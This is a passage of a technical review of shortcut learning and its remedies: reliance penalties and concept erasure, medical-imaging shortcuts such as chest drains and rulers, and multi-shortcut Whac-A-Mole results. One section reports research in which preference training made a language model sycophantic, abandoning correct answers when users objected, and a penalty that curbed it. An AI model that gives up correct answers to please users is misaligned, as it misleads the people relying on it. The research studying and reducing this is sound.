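**Movement.** When Fel and colleagues kept penalising the original direction, worst-group accuracy rose, but the encoder gradually represented the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They explain this with a small linear model. An encoder W processes the input, a fixed projection P removes the old background direction, and a linear readout w produces the output. If x is the background value and δ is the error in the output, the part of the encoder that handles the background changes at the rate

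−(Pw) · E[δx]

Neither factor depends on how well the projection removed the background, so the model starts relying on the background again at the first training step. If the loss is squared error, the background is unrelated to the core features, Pw has length 1 and the step size is 0.01, the first step restores 1% of the lost reliance. The background returns along Pw, the direction that already carries the core features to the readout. Its return slows as the remaining error becomes less correlated with the background.

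Re-estimating the direction during training lets the penalty track the background as the model changes. Fel and colleagues tested this with gradient × input at the last layer, updating the direction every 50 steps. Averaged over ten runs, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, reliance on the background grew back before each update, and accuracy temporarily dropped more sharply afterwards. Some of the gain could come from further training, but runs with longer gaps between updates also took longer to improve, which suggests that the updates contributed.

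The gradient × input penalty multiplies the readout's sensitivity by the image's position along the background direction v, so it can reach zero in two ways. The readout can stop using the background, or the encoder can give every image the same background value. When v was updated regularly, the encoder removed the background differences. The average activations for waterbirds on land and on water merged, as did those for landbirds, and at the last layer even a nonlinear probe could no longer tell the backgrounds apart. Under the plain gradient penalty, all four groups stayed separate.

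For a bird classifier, losing this information is harmless and may even help, since later layers can no longer use it. The loss would matter if the model needed the concept for something else, as Joshi and colleagues found with negation, or if someone wanted to keep monitoring it. Fel and colleagues could prevent the loss by blocking the training signal that reaches the encoder through the position factor, so that training could reduce the penalty only by lowering the readout's sensitivity. As they gradually let more of that signal through, the background stayed readable until the signal reached a certain strength, then abruptly became unreadable. This happened sooner with a stronger penalty.

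Information about a concept can survive in nonlinear form after linear erasure. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, which erases a concept rather than penalising reliance on it, at block 9 while training all of DINOv2. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again two layers later.

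LEACE equalises the average activations on land and water but not their covariances. Suppose a bird value c is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a second value k equals c on water and −c on land. If both kinds of bird are equally common on each background, c and k average zero on both, so a linear probe cannot reduce its expected loss below that of a constant guess. But c × k is 1 for every image with water and −1 for every image with land. The next layers can compute that product as

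(|c + k| − |c − k|) / 2

because two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value. The network's actual code need not be this simple, but the measured covariances did differ between the backgrounds. At the same layer, the reliance penalties left the original direction with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the background had no need to take a hidden form.

Very frequent updates to the projection that erases a feature can make the feature more likely to survive in nonlinear form. Fel and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data and re-estimated the projection at different intervals. With at least 20 steps between updates, the unwanted feature kept returning in linear form, and erasing it again cut accuracy to about 50%. That is below the 65.2% achievable without the feature, because the returning feature shared a direction with the core features. With ten steps or fewer, linear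 probes found almost no trace of the feature, yet accuracy after another erasure stayed at 80%, close to the best possible 80.6%, because the network was still using the feature through a nonlinear code. The comparison used one run per setting and tested projection rather than a penalty.

The code is useful only if later layers can decode it. When Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block above the projection, a nonlinear probe could still find the feature, but accuracy fell to 50%. Applying the constraint just before a linear output layer therefore prevents the model from using the code, but the concept can still move to another direction.

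### Why a good detector can be a poor target

The best direction for detecting a concept is usually not the direction along which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two values:

- z₁ = background + brightness
- z₂ = brightness

The best probe is z₁ − z₂, with direction (1, −1), which cancels the brightness and recovers the background exactly. A penalty on that direction is zero when the readout gives z₁ and z₂ equal weights. The readout could therefore use z₁ + z₂ = background + 2 × brightness without penalty, even though this score still changes by the full amount when the background changes.

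Changing only the background moves the activations along (1, 0). A penalty on that direction forces the weight on z₁ to zero, so the readout can use only the brightness. The difference of means finds this direction if brightness is equally common on both backgrounds. In general, if v is the direction of change and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the best linear probe points along Σ⁻¹v. This matches the direction of v for every v only if the activations vary equally in every direction.

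Sparse autoencoders contain both kinds of direction. In the earlier example, the encoder weights for "water" were (1, −1.33) and the decoder direction was (1, 0). Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder weights to detect a concept and the decoder direction to penalise reliance on it.

The comparison used a frozen DINOv2 and gradient × input, with the same penalty strengths for every direction. Penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for a logistic-regression probe fitted to the same balanced images. Penalising the direction that best separated the two backgrounds by least squares gave only 61% with a linear readout and 63% with a nonlinear one. Rotating the penalised direction away from the difference of means steadily lowered accuracy.

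Even a good probe trained on balanced data is therefore not enough. A difference of means also needs balanced data, as LEACE's reversal of the shortcut showed.

### Penalties that apply only in some images

A rule that applies to every image can be too crude. Fel and colleagues also used a conditional penalty, which applies only when another concept is active. They trained readouts on a frozen image model, DINOv3, using concepts from a sparse autoencoder. One rule for recognising golf balls was to rely on the tee if the picture showed one, and on the ball otherwise.

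They checked the result by covering parts of the pictures. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the "golf ball" score by about 27%, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7%. For a readout trained to rely on the ball, covering the tee made no difference and covering the ball lowered the score by about 50%. This is better evidence than a small training penalty because it measures the effect of changing the picture itself. It also shows how completely the method depends on the person's choice, since most users would want the model to ignore a cue like a tee.

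### Sycophancy in language models

The same penalty can act on a language model's preferences. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, here meaning that a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They trained OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. After training, the model abandoned 32% of its correct answers, up from 12%, although the data contained no open examples of this behaviour. In about half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model that gave in 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected answer. Training on those pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers cut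 it to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, because the signal was spread across the whole dataset.

Fel and colleagues estimated a sycophancy direction by comparing the pre-DPO model's activations when it gave in with those when it kept its answer. During DPO, they penalised the direction's effect on the model's preference for the chosen answer. With the gradient × input penalty, sycophancy stayed near its original level while the model kept the gains from DPO on six benchmarks, and the method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data and changing the rewards reduced sycophancy only by giving up some of those gains, much as a lower learning rate did. The shuffle and noise penalties also failed, although they had worked on Waterbirds, so the choice of penalty mattered more here. The original direction's AUROC for detecting sycophancy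 fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a new linear probe still detected it perfectly. Both the direction and the behavioural test came from disputes over multiple-choice questions, so the result is weaker evidence about flattery or agreement in ordinary conversation.

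## Evidence from chest X-rays and skin images

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung, or *pneumothorax*, by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the drain in patients already being treated, although it would be most useful for patients not yet diagnosed. Medical images contain many cues like this. These cues occur naturally, so they provide a more realistic test of the methods than the artificial ones in Waterbirds, but they are also harder to label and swap between images.

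### Drains, hospital marks and plasters

The best-known measurement of the drain shortcut comes from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who trained a network on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites the network's AUROC for pneumothorax as 0.940 on images with a drain and 0.770 on images without one. Some of that gap may arise because doctors often leave a small pneumothorax undrained, and a small pneumothorax is harder to see.

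In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks for detecting pneumonia could also identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. This helped them predict pneumonia because it was more common at some hospitals than at others. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cues in skin photographs. Sticking plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a model can treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Rulers and pen marks appear more often beside malignant lesions.

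Pedersen and colleagues tested whether the drain shortcut persists in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on X-rays and medical text. They left its image network unchanged and trained linear probes on NIH-CXR14 to detect pneumothorax. The final probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than the older network's. An earlier study found that six models of this type, including MedCLIP, all did better on images with drains.

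The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. If each figure compares patients within one group, as the published group sizes suggest, a model that used only the drain would score about 0.5 in both groups and show no gap. The drain labels are also unreliable. People labelled drains only in images with pneumothorax, and a network labelled the rest. It marked a drain in 46% of the test images without pneumothorax, compared with 63% of those with it. Pedersen and colleagues also looked at five images themselves, and three had a drain despite the label "no drain".

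### A first concept model for X-rays

A bottleneck whose concepts describe only signs of disease should rely less on drains and hospital marks. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked GPT-4 which visual signs help to recognise each disease on a chest X-ray. They then used BioViL, a model trained on X-rays and their reports, to measure how closely each region of an image matched each sign. They averaged the matches over all regions to get a score for each concept, and a linear label head predicted the disease from these scores.

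They tested this model on datasets in which a correlation in the training set was reversed in the test set. In one dataset, every normal training image came from a patient aged 16 or younger and every abnormal one from a patient aged 70 or older. The test set had the opposite pairing, so a model that recognised only age would score 0%. Standard training scored 3.3%, a linear classifier on BioViL's image features 9.4%, a label-free CBM 32.9%, and the model with GPT-4's concepts 50.7%. The last score is a large improvement, but it is about what guessing would achieve with two classes. When the shortcut was the patient's sex, the linear classifier scored 71.6% and the concept model 79.6%.

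### How KnoBo builds its concepts

A year later, *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues) introduced *knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks* (KnoBo), which take their concepts from medical documents. The method has three steps.

1. Collect the concepts. KnoBo uses the disease names as search terms in a library of medical texts. GPT-4 reads the ten best matches for each term and writes yes-or-no questions that an image could answer, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions must not name the disease. Each new question becomes another search term, and the search continues until the list has about 200 questions.
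2. Learn to score them. For each question, a smaller language model reads 2,000 radiologists' reports from a separate collection of X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, and decides whether the answer is yes. A logistic regression then learns to predict that answer from the image. KnoBo keeps the 150 questions that these classifiers answer most accurately.
3. Train the label head. A language model states whether each concept should count for a class (+1) or against it (−1), and training penalises weights that disagree.

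With N classes and K concepts, the penalty in the third step is

L_prior = (1 / NK) × Σ |tanh(w) − w_prior|

where w is a weight in the label head, w_prior is its expected sign, and tanh squeezes the weight into the range from −1 to 1. If a concept should count for a disease, a weight of 2 adds 0.04 to the sum, a weight of 0 adds 1, and a weight of −2 adds 1.96. The label head can therefore use an unexpected sign only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

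Skin photographs rarely come with written reports, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write descriptions of 56,590 of them. Two medical students rated samples of the concepts. The PubMed concepts averaged 3.70 out of 4 for X-rays and 3.83 for skin on relevance to diagnosis, but only 2.77 and 3.20 on whether a person could check them from an image.

### What KnoBo gains, and from which part

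Yang and colleagues built ten two-class datasets, five of X-rays and five of skin images, in which each class came entirely from one group of patients or one source. In one X-ray dataset, the images of one disease came from NIH-CXR14 and those of the other from CheXpert, another large public collection. In the other four, the classes differed by sex, age, race, or whether the patient was standing or lying down. In the skin datasets, they differed by sex, age, skin colour, the lesion's place on the body, or the hospital. The table gives average accuracy on images that pair class with group or source as in training, and on images with the pairing reversed.

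| Model | X-rays, same pairing | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pairing | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| Post-hoc CBM with a second predictor | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| Network trained on concept labels, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
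| KnoBo without expected signs | 91.6% | 48.1% | 86.5% | 69.1% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

The paper's headline gains for KnoBo, 41.8 points on X-rays and 22.9 on skin images, are measured against the fine-tuned transformer. That is a weak baseline here because fine-tuning every layer lets the network adapt more fully to the shortcut. Against a linear classifier on frozen features, the gains are 28.1 and 18.4 points.

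The fourth row helps separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of its training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the network in that row on the same concept labels that KnoBo's encoder uses, but let a linear classifier use all of its features. On X-rays, it came within four points of KnoBo, so most of the benefit there may come from the extra training data. On skin images, the bottleneck added 11 points. The network without a bottleneck also did worse on ordinary X-ray datasets, averaging 67.0% compared with KnoBo's 73.1%.

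The post-hoc CBM used KnoBo's list of concepts, but its second predictor could also use the image features directly. This cancelled the benefit of the bottleneck, and the model did no better than the linear classifier on the reversed images.

The medical library made little difference to accuracy. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without reading any documents, average accuracy over both pairings was 72.9% on X-rays and 78.4% on skin images. It was 74.3% and 78.3% with PubMed articles, and 72.0% and 77.5% with textbooks. The expected signs mattered more, at least on X-rays, where removing them lowered accuracy on the reversed images by 10.7 points.

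KnoBo's scores varied widely between shortcuts. On reversed X-rays, it scored 78.6% when the shortcut was sex and 79.0% when it was race, but only 38.8% for age, 45.3% for the patient's position and 52.3% for the source of the image. A score below 50% means the shortcut still misled the model more often than not. Some of the concepts may vary with age or position, since a frail patient who has to lie down for an X-ray is likely to have more abnormal findings. KnoBo did much better on skin images when the shortcut was the hospital, scoring 77.5% compared with 10.0% for the fine-tuned transformer.

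KnoBo did this without any images that broke the correlation, even for choosing its settings. However, its concept classifiers learned from a different collection that lacked the planted link between class and group. KnoBo would lose that advantage if the only available concept labels came from the biased data, as in TravelingBirds.

It is also unclear how much the meaning of the concepts matters. A label head that receives only 150 numbers may have less access to the shortcut, whatever those numbers represent. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by giving KnoBo and a linear classifier the same number of inputs, and KnoBo was more accurate at every size they tried. But they drew KnoBo's smaller sets of inputs at random from the real concepts. Training the same model on medically meaningless questions would test this more directly.

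### When the images come from somewhere new

A bottleneck can also fail because the same concept looks different in images from a new source. In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two CBMs on the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset, using 22 annotated skin concepts. They tested the models on Diverse Dermatology Images, which has 656 photographs with more varied skin tones and less common diseases. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 65.7% for one model and from 77.7% to 62.9% for the other. Versions trained to follow clinical knowledge about the concepts did no better, scoring 62.1% and 62.3% on the new photographs.

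A CBM for white blood cells dropped much further, from 99.8% to 37.4%, on images with a different stain and imaging device. Most cells in the original images had bluish cytoplasm, but in the new images it was pink, so a score for cytoplasm colour no longer meant the same thing.

He and colleagues corrected such scores without retraining. They recorded the average and spread of each concept's scores for every class in the original data, then compared these with scores from four or eight labelled images per class from the new source. If a concept's scores had shifted too far for more than half of the classes, they set its score to zero. If the scores had shifted for fewer classes and the concept was normally present in one of those classes, they doubled its score.

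Correction with four images per class raised accuracy on the new skin photographs from 65.7% to 70.3% in the first model and from 62.9% to 64.2% in the second, and changed accuracy on the original data by less than one point. Fine-tuning the first model on eight images per class gave 69.7% on the new photographs but lowered its accuracy on the original data to 61.4%. The correction raised the first model's F1 score by only 1.7 points, so part of its accuracy gain may come from predicting the more common class more often. He and colleagues did not test a network without a bottleneck, so it is unclear whether using concepts made adapting to the new photographs easier or harder.

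### Finding artefacts with Reveal2Revise

Most medical classifiers have no bottleneck. *Reveal2Revise*, which Pahde and colleagues extended in 2025, works on such networks. It looks for possible shortcuts, estimates a concept direction for each, reduces the network's reliance on that direction, and tests the result.

The method first calculates how much each internal feature contributed to each prediction. It then groups images whose predictions relied on similar features, and separately groups features that contributed to similar predictions. A cluster far from the others may indicate an artefact, so a person checks its images. For a melanoma classifier, one such cluster contained images with rulers, and another contained images with the black circle that some microscopes leave around a lesion.

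A common shortcut can be harder to notice than a rare one. Pahde and colleagues added the same noise to half of the heart recordings for one condition. The affected recordings were too common to stand out as unusual, but clustering the model's internal features still exposed the noise.

After a person marks some examples of an artefact, a linear classifier estimates a concept direction for it. The method ranks the remaining images by their position along that direction, so the person can check the most likely ones first, correct the labels and fit the direction again. This works only in a layer that represents the artefact well. For pacemakers on chest X-rays, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.98 at the tenth convolutional layer of one network but 0.70 at the fourth. The method also found rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

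### Three ways to suppress the direction

To reduce reliance on an artefact, Pahde and colleagues compared three methods from a family called *ClArC*, short for "class artifact compensation".

- *P-ClArC* edits the activations of every image. It replaces the activations a with a − λ(x)h, where h is the artefact's direction, and chooses λ(x) so that the image ends up at the average position of clean images.
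- *Reactive P-ClArC* makes the same edit only when a condition is met, such as when the direction indicates that the artefact is present.
- *RR-ClArC* trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly a small step along h changes its output, like the gradient penalty that Fel and colleagues used.

Suppose clean images average 1 along the direction that represents a ruler, and an image with a ruler is at 5. P-ClArC moves that image to 1. It also moves a clean image from 2 to 1, which may remove information about the lesion. The reactive version is meant to leave the clean image unchanged.

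Pahde and colleagues added an artefact to the training images of only one class in each dataset: a black microscope circle to 20% of the melanoma photographs, a timestamp to 10% of the images of diseased digestive tracts, and extra brightness to 10% of the X-rays showing an enlarged heart. For the biased test, they added the artefact to images of all classes. Each cell below gives a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images, then on biased ones. The last row gives results for penalising reliance on the artefact's pixels, using the method of Ross and colleagues with exact masks.

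| Method | Microscope circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87%, 28% | 97%, 62% | 81%, 44% |
| P-ClArC | 82%, 59% | 83%, 92% | 72%, 76% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87%, 60% | 97%, 92% | 81%, 76% |
| RR-ClArC | 86%, 76% | 97%, 96% | 82%, 79% |
| Pixel penalty | 84%, 51% | 97%, 82% | – |

RR-ClArC almost closed the gap for the timestamp and the brightness, and closed most of it for the microscope circle. Editing every image reduced accuracy on clean ones, as in the ruler example, but the reactive version avoided that loss. The loss was larger in VGG16, an older network. There, P-ClArC cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%. The pixel penalty worked best on that network for the two artefacts it could be applied to. It could not be applied to the extra brightness, which has no specific location to mask.

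Penalising a direction failed on a vision transformer. RR-ClArC brought the measured sensitivity along each artefact's direction to 0.00, but accuracy on the biased images rose only from 27% to 31% for the microscope circle and from 25% to 31% for brightness, and stayed at 42% for the timestamp. The artefacts must therefore have affected the output in a way the chosen direction did not capture. They may occupy several directions, or the linear classifier may have found a direction good for detecting them but poor for penalising. Penalising pixels worked better on this network for the microscope circle, with 59% accuracy on the biased images, but reached only 54% for the timestamp.

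### Planted artefacts are easier than real ones

Pahde and colleagues located real rulers, plasters and pacemakers in images, but they report accuracy after correction only for artefacts added to the images artificially. Measuring that accuracy for real plasters would require pictures of the same lesion with and without a plaster, or enough patients in every combination of plaster and diagnosis.

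At least 80% of the images in each affected class had no planted artefact, so the networks also had to learn signs of the disease. Real shortcuts can be more common; in the NIH-CXR14 test set, 63% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain. CBDebug's result on real artefacts in skin photographs was barely better than chance, which suggests that success with planted artefacts may not carry over to real ones.

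### A language model looks for chest drains

Fel and colleagues tested their reliance penalties on the drain shortcut. They selected 1,152 training X-rays from CheXpert, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They froze the image encoder and trained only a linear readout. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain.

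They used a language model to look for the shortcut instead of specifying it in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder's activations and kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activated the feature most, with the relevant areas highlighted, and the model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a spurious cue.

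The model was given two sets of instructions for selecting features. The first explained that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a drain and asked about tubes and lines, and the model selected 24 features. The second did not mention drains and asked only for cues that were not evidence of pneumothorax. The model then selected 38 features, 18 of which were also among the 24. The additional features responded to things such as electrodes, text printed on the image, and the image border.

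Fel and colleagues turned the selected features into directions they could penalise. They scored 600 other X-rays by how strongly those features were active. Within each diagnosis, they paired the 40% of images with the highest scores with the 40% with the lowest, which gave 240 pairs. The average difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring images gave one direction. The main ways the pairs differed from one another gave up to seven more. Using eight directions worked better than using one, and the extra directions could capture drains on different sides of the chest or at different angles.

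Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several penalties, including the two based on gradients, matched or exceeded 56.0% when they used the directions from the language model's choices. Penalties that used one direction from drain labels closed most of the gap between standard and balanced training, and so did erasure methods, as expected with a frozen encoder and a linear readout.

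With 25 patients in a group, one patient changes the result by four points. If the true accuracy is 56%, the standard error is

√(0.56 × 0.44 / 25) = 0.099

or about 10 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 75%. Averaging three training runs does not narrow it much, because all three use the same patients. The test therefore cannot show that a penalty beats balanced training by a few points. Even the 23-point gap between standard and balanced training is less than two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, though comparing the models patient by patient would be more precise. Taking the lowest of four noisy group scores also tends to make every method look worse than it is.

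The balanced model scored 56.0% on its worst group, only slightly better than guessing. A model trained with a penalty can match that score and still be too inaccurate for any hospital to use.

The language model saw no drain labels, but other parts of the experiment used them. Fel and colleagues chose the 600 X-rays so that each combination of pneumothorax and drain appeared equally often, and they chose the penalty settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 labelled validation patients. A hospital that had not noticed the shortcut could not take either step. Software also produced the drain labels, so errors like those in NIH-CXR14 may have put some patients in the wrong group. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can recognise a drain among autoencoder features, but weaker evidence that the whole procedure would work for an unknown shortcut.

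### An attention head that looks at the corner

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a shortcut in a different part of the network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and each of its *attention heads* controls how much information to take from each patch. Muhumuza and Kalenzi examined all 144 heads of one such network. On the first X-ray they tried, one head placed 34.6% of its attention on a corner patch containing printed text, compared with the 0.5% each patch would get if attention were spread evenly.

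In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), the head gave the top-left corner more than twice as much attention as the central region. When the researchers painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average in those 123 images and stayed about the same in the others. The behaviour persisted in 121 of the 123 images after they trained every layer further on X-rays.

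The head probably responds to contrast rather than to hospital codes as such. It came from a network trained on everyday photographs, and high contrast in the corner best predicted its behaviour. Covering the text with a plain grey square even increased its attention there. The strong contrast of printed text on a dark X-ray would be enough to attract this kind of head.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then ablated the head in a classifier for chest conditions. Only 10 of 200 predictions changed, and they changed about as often in the images where the head had focused on the corner (4.9%) as in the rest (5.2%). Ablating this head and two others changed 10% of predictions, again with no significant difference between the two groups (9.8% and 11.7%).

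Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the annotations in many places, so removing a few heads leaves the shortcut intact. This is plausible, because Sharma's aircraft classifier barely changed when he switched off a single feature. But the result would look the same if their network had never used the annotations. It is also doubtful that the two additional heads carry the shortcut, because neither concentrated on a single patch more than many ordinary heads did. Painting out the text and counting how many diagnoses changed would show whether the network used the annotations. Muhumuza and Kalenzi painted out the text, but they measured the effect on the head's attention instead of on the diagnoses.

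## What happens when a model has several shortcuts

A chest X-ray can show a drain, electrodes and printed text at once, and a network may use all three. Waterbirds has only one planted cue, so researchers can't use it to study what happens to a model's other shortcuts when a method removes one.

### UrbanCars and the Whac-A-Mole result

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset for telling urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each image contains two planted shortcuts, the scene behind the car and an object to its right. Urban scenes include alleys and crosswalks, and urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs. Country scenes include forest roads and field roads, and country objects include cows and horses.

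In the training set, the background matches the type of car in 95% of images. The object also matches in 95%, independently of the background. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is ten of the 4,000 training images per class. In the test set, all eight groups are the same size.

Li and colleagues report *gaps*. A gap is the accuracy on images where the named cue points to the wrong class, minus the average accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training set. The table includes GroupDRO and SUBG, which discards training images until all the groups it is given are the same size.

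| Method | Shortcut labels used | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both cues are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| SUBG | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
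| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| SUBG | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

GroupDRO nearly closed the background gap when given labels for the background alone, but it more than doubled the object gap. SUBG, given labels for the object alone, closed the object gap but made the background gap four times as large. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Using labels for both shortcuts avoided the problem but left SUBG with only 80 training images, which probably explains its low average accuracy.

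The results are less discouraging for images where both cues are wrong. Accuracy on these images, which is the average accuracy plus the gap in the last column, was 28.4% under standard training and between 30.7% and 56.8% in the four rows that use labels for one shortcut. The methods therefore helped on the hardest images, but they did harm on images where only the unlabelled cue was wrong.

Methods that guess the groups had the same difficulty, because a network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one epoch, the standard network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. An epoch later, the two figures were about equal. JTT uses the mistakes of a briefly trained model, so which of its final gaps was larger depended on when that first model stopped training. When the first model trained for one epoch, the final background gap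 was 8.1 points and the object gap was 13.3. When it trained for two, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

Alavi repeated the experiment in 2026 with different training settings. JTT again narrowed the background gap, from 8.3 points to 1.2, and widened the object gap, from 10.1 to 16.4. Even so, its worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 71.2%.

### A watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a box factory or someone who works there. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a similar watermark to every validation image.

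Adding the watermark cut a ResNet-50's accuracy over all 1,000 classes from 76.1% to 49.4%, while the model's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet were 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons with the watermark. LAION, the web dataset used to train some of those models, also contains watermarked carton images.

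ImageNet provides weaker evidence of the Whac-A-Mole effect than UrbanCars does. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures, for example, increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 points to 36, but the validation set has only 50 cartons, so the increase amounts to three images. The fall in accuracy over all classes grew only from 25.4 to 25.9 points.

The proposed remedy, *Last Layer Ensemble*, trains several last layers on one shared set of features. One layer trains on unaltered images, and each of the others trains on images with one kind of alteration, such as a new background or a different object. Another classifier estimates which kind of alteration a test image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. Separate layers help because the alterations can conflict. For instance, changing an image's texture can make the watermark more prominent.

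On UrbanCars, Last Layer Ensemble reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. It needs no shortcut labels on individual images, but its users must know every type of shortcut in advance and be able to alter it.

### The salience rule

Alavi's theory explains when removing one shortcut harms a group. Suppose a cue agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training images. Its *salience* is the logarithm of the odds that it is right:

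s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ))

If the cues are independent within each class, a logistic regression with unlimited data learns to add up these saliences. A shortcut is *covered* if training edits replace it at random while leaving the core feature and the label alone. A covered shortcut gets a weight of zero. The model's margin on a group is then

core salience + saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − saliences of uncovered shortcuts that disagree

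and the model classifies the group correctly if the margin is above zero. This applies to images whose core cue is itself right.

For example, suppose the core cue agrees with the label in 90% of training images, the background in 95%, and a watermark in 92%. Their saliences are then log 9 = 2.197, log 19 = 2.944, and log 11.5 = 2.442.

| Group | Nothing covered | Background covered | Watermark covered | Both covered |
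|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 7.583 | 4.639 | 5.141 | 2.197 |
| Only the watermark disagrees | 2.699 | −0.245 | 5.141 | 2.197 |
| Only the background disagrees | 1.695 | 4.639 | −0.747 | 2.197 |
| Both disagree | −3.189 | −0.245 | −0.747 | 2.197 |

The second row shows the Whac-A-Mole effect. Before any editing, the core cue and the background together outweigh the misleading watermark. After the background is covered, the watermark outweighs the core cue, and the model misclassifies a group it previously classified correctly. Meanwhile, the worst group's margin improves from −3.189 to −0.245.

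Alavi proves that both patterns hold generally under the theory's assumptions. Worst-group accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts, because the worst group is always the one in which every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label, and covering one of those shortcuts can only help that group. But in a group where a shortcut agrees with the label, covering it lowers the group's margin by the shortcut's salience. If the model classified that group correctly before, it now misclassifies it if the margin was no larger than the salience.

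Even if worst-group accuracy never falls, it may not rise. In the example, the model still gets the worst group wrong after training covers the background, so worst-group accuracy stays at 0%. The model now gets two groups wrong instead of one, so if all four groups were equally common, accuracy on images with an intact core cue would drop from 75% to 50%.

The model classifies all groups correctly once the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, so covering every shortcut is not always necessary. If the watermark agreed with the label in only 85% of training images, its salience would be 1.735, less than the core's 2.197, and covering the background alone would be enough. Zheng and Makar's *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal* (2022) proposed first identifying the relevant shortcuts and then using them to train a robust model.

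The rule also means that a wider gap on UrbanCars is not enough to show that reliance on the other shortcut has grown. In this model, the watermark's weight is 2.442 both before and after training covers the background, so reliance on the watermark has not changed. The group does worse because it has lost a helpful cue.

These results assume a linear model, shortcuts that are independent within each class, and edits that change only the shortcut and are applied to every training image. If only half the images are edited, the background still agrees with the label in about 72.5% of the training data and keeps a salience of roughly 0.97. The model then still classifies the group with the misleading watermark correctly, with a margin of about 0.72, but the worst group's margin improves only to about −1.21. In simulations of half-edited training, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

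### Two shortcuts in bird photographs

To test the rule on a deep network, Alavi added a semi-transparent watermark to Waterbirds. The background matched the label in 95% of training images and the watermark in 90%. A ResNet-50 with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, where the worst group was birds for which both cues were misleading. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%, covering the watermark to 85.8%, and covering both to 98.2%.

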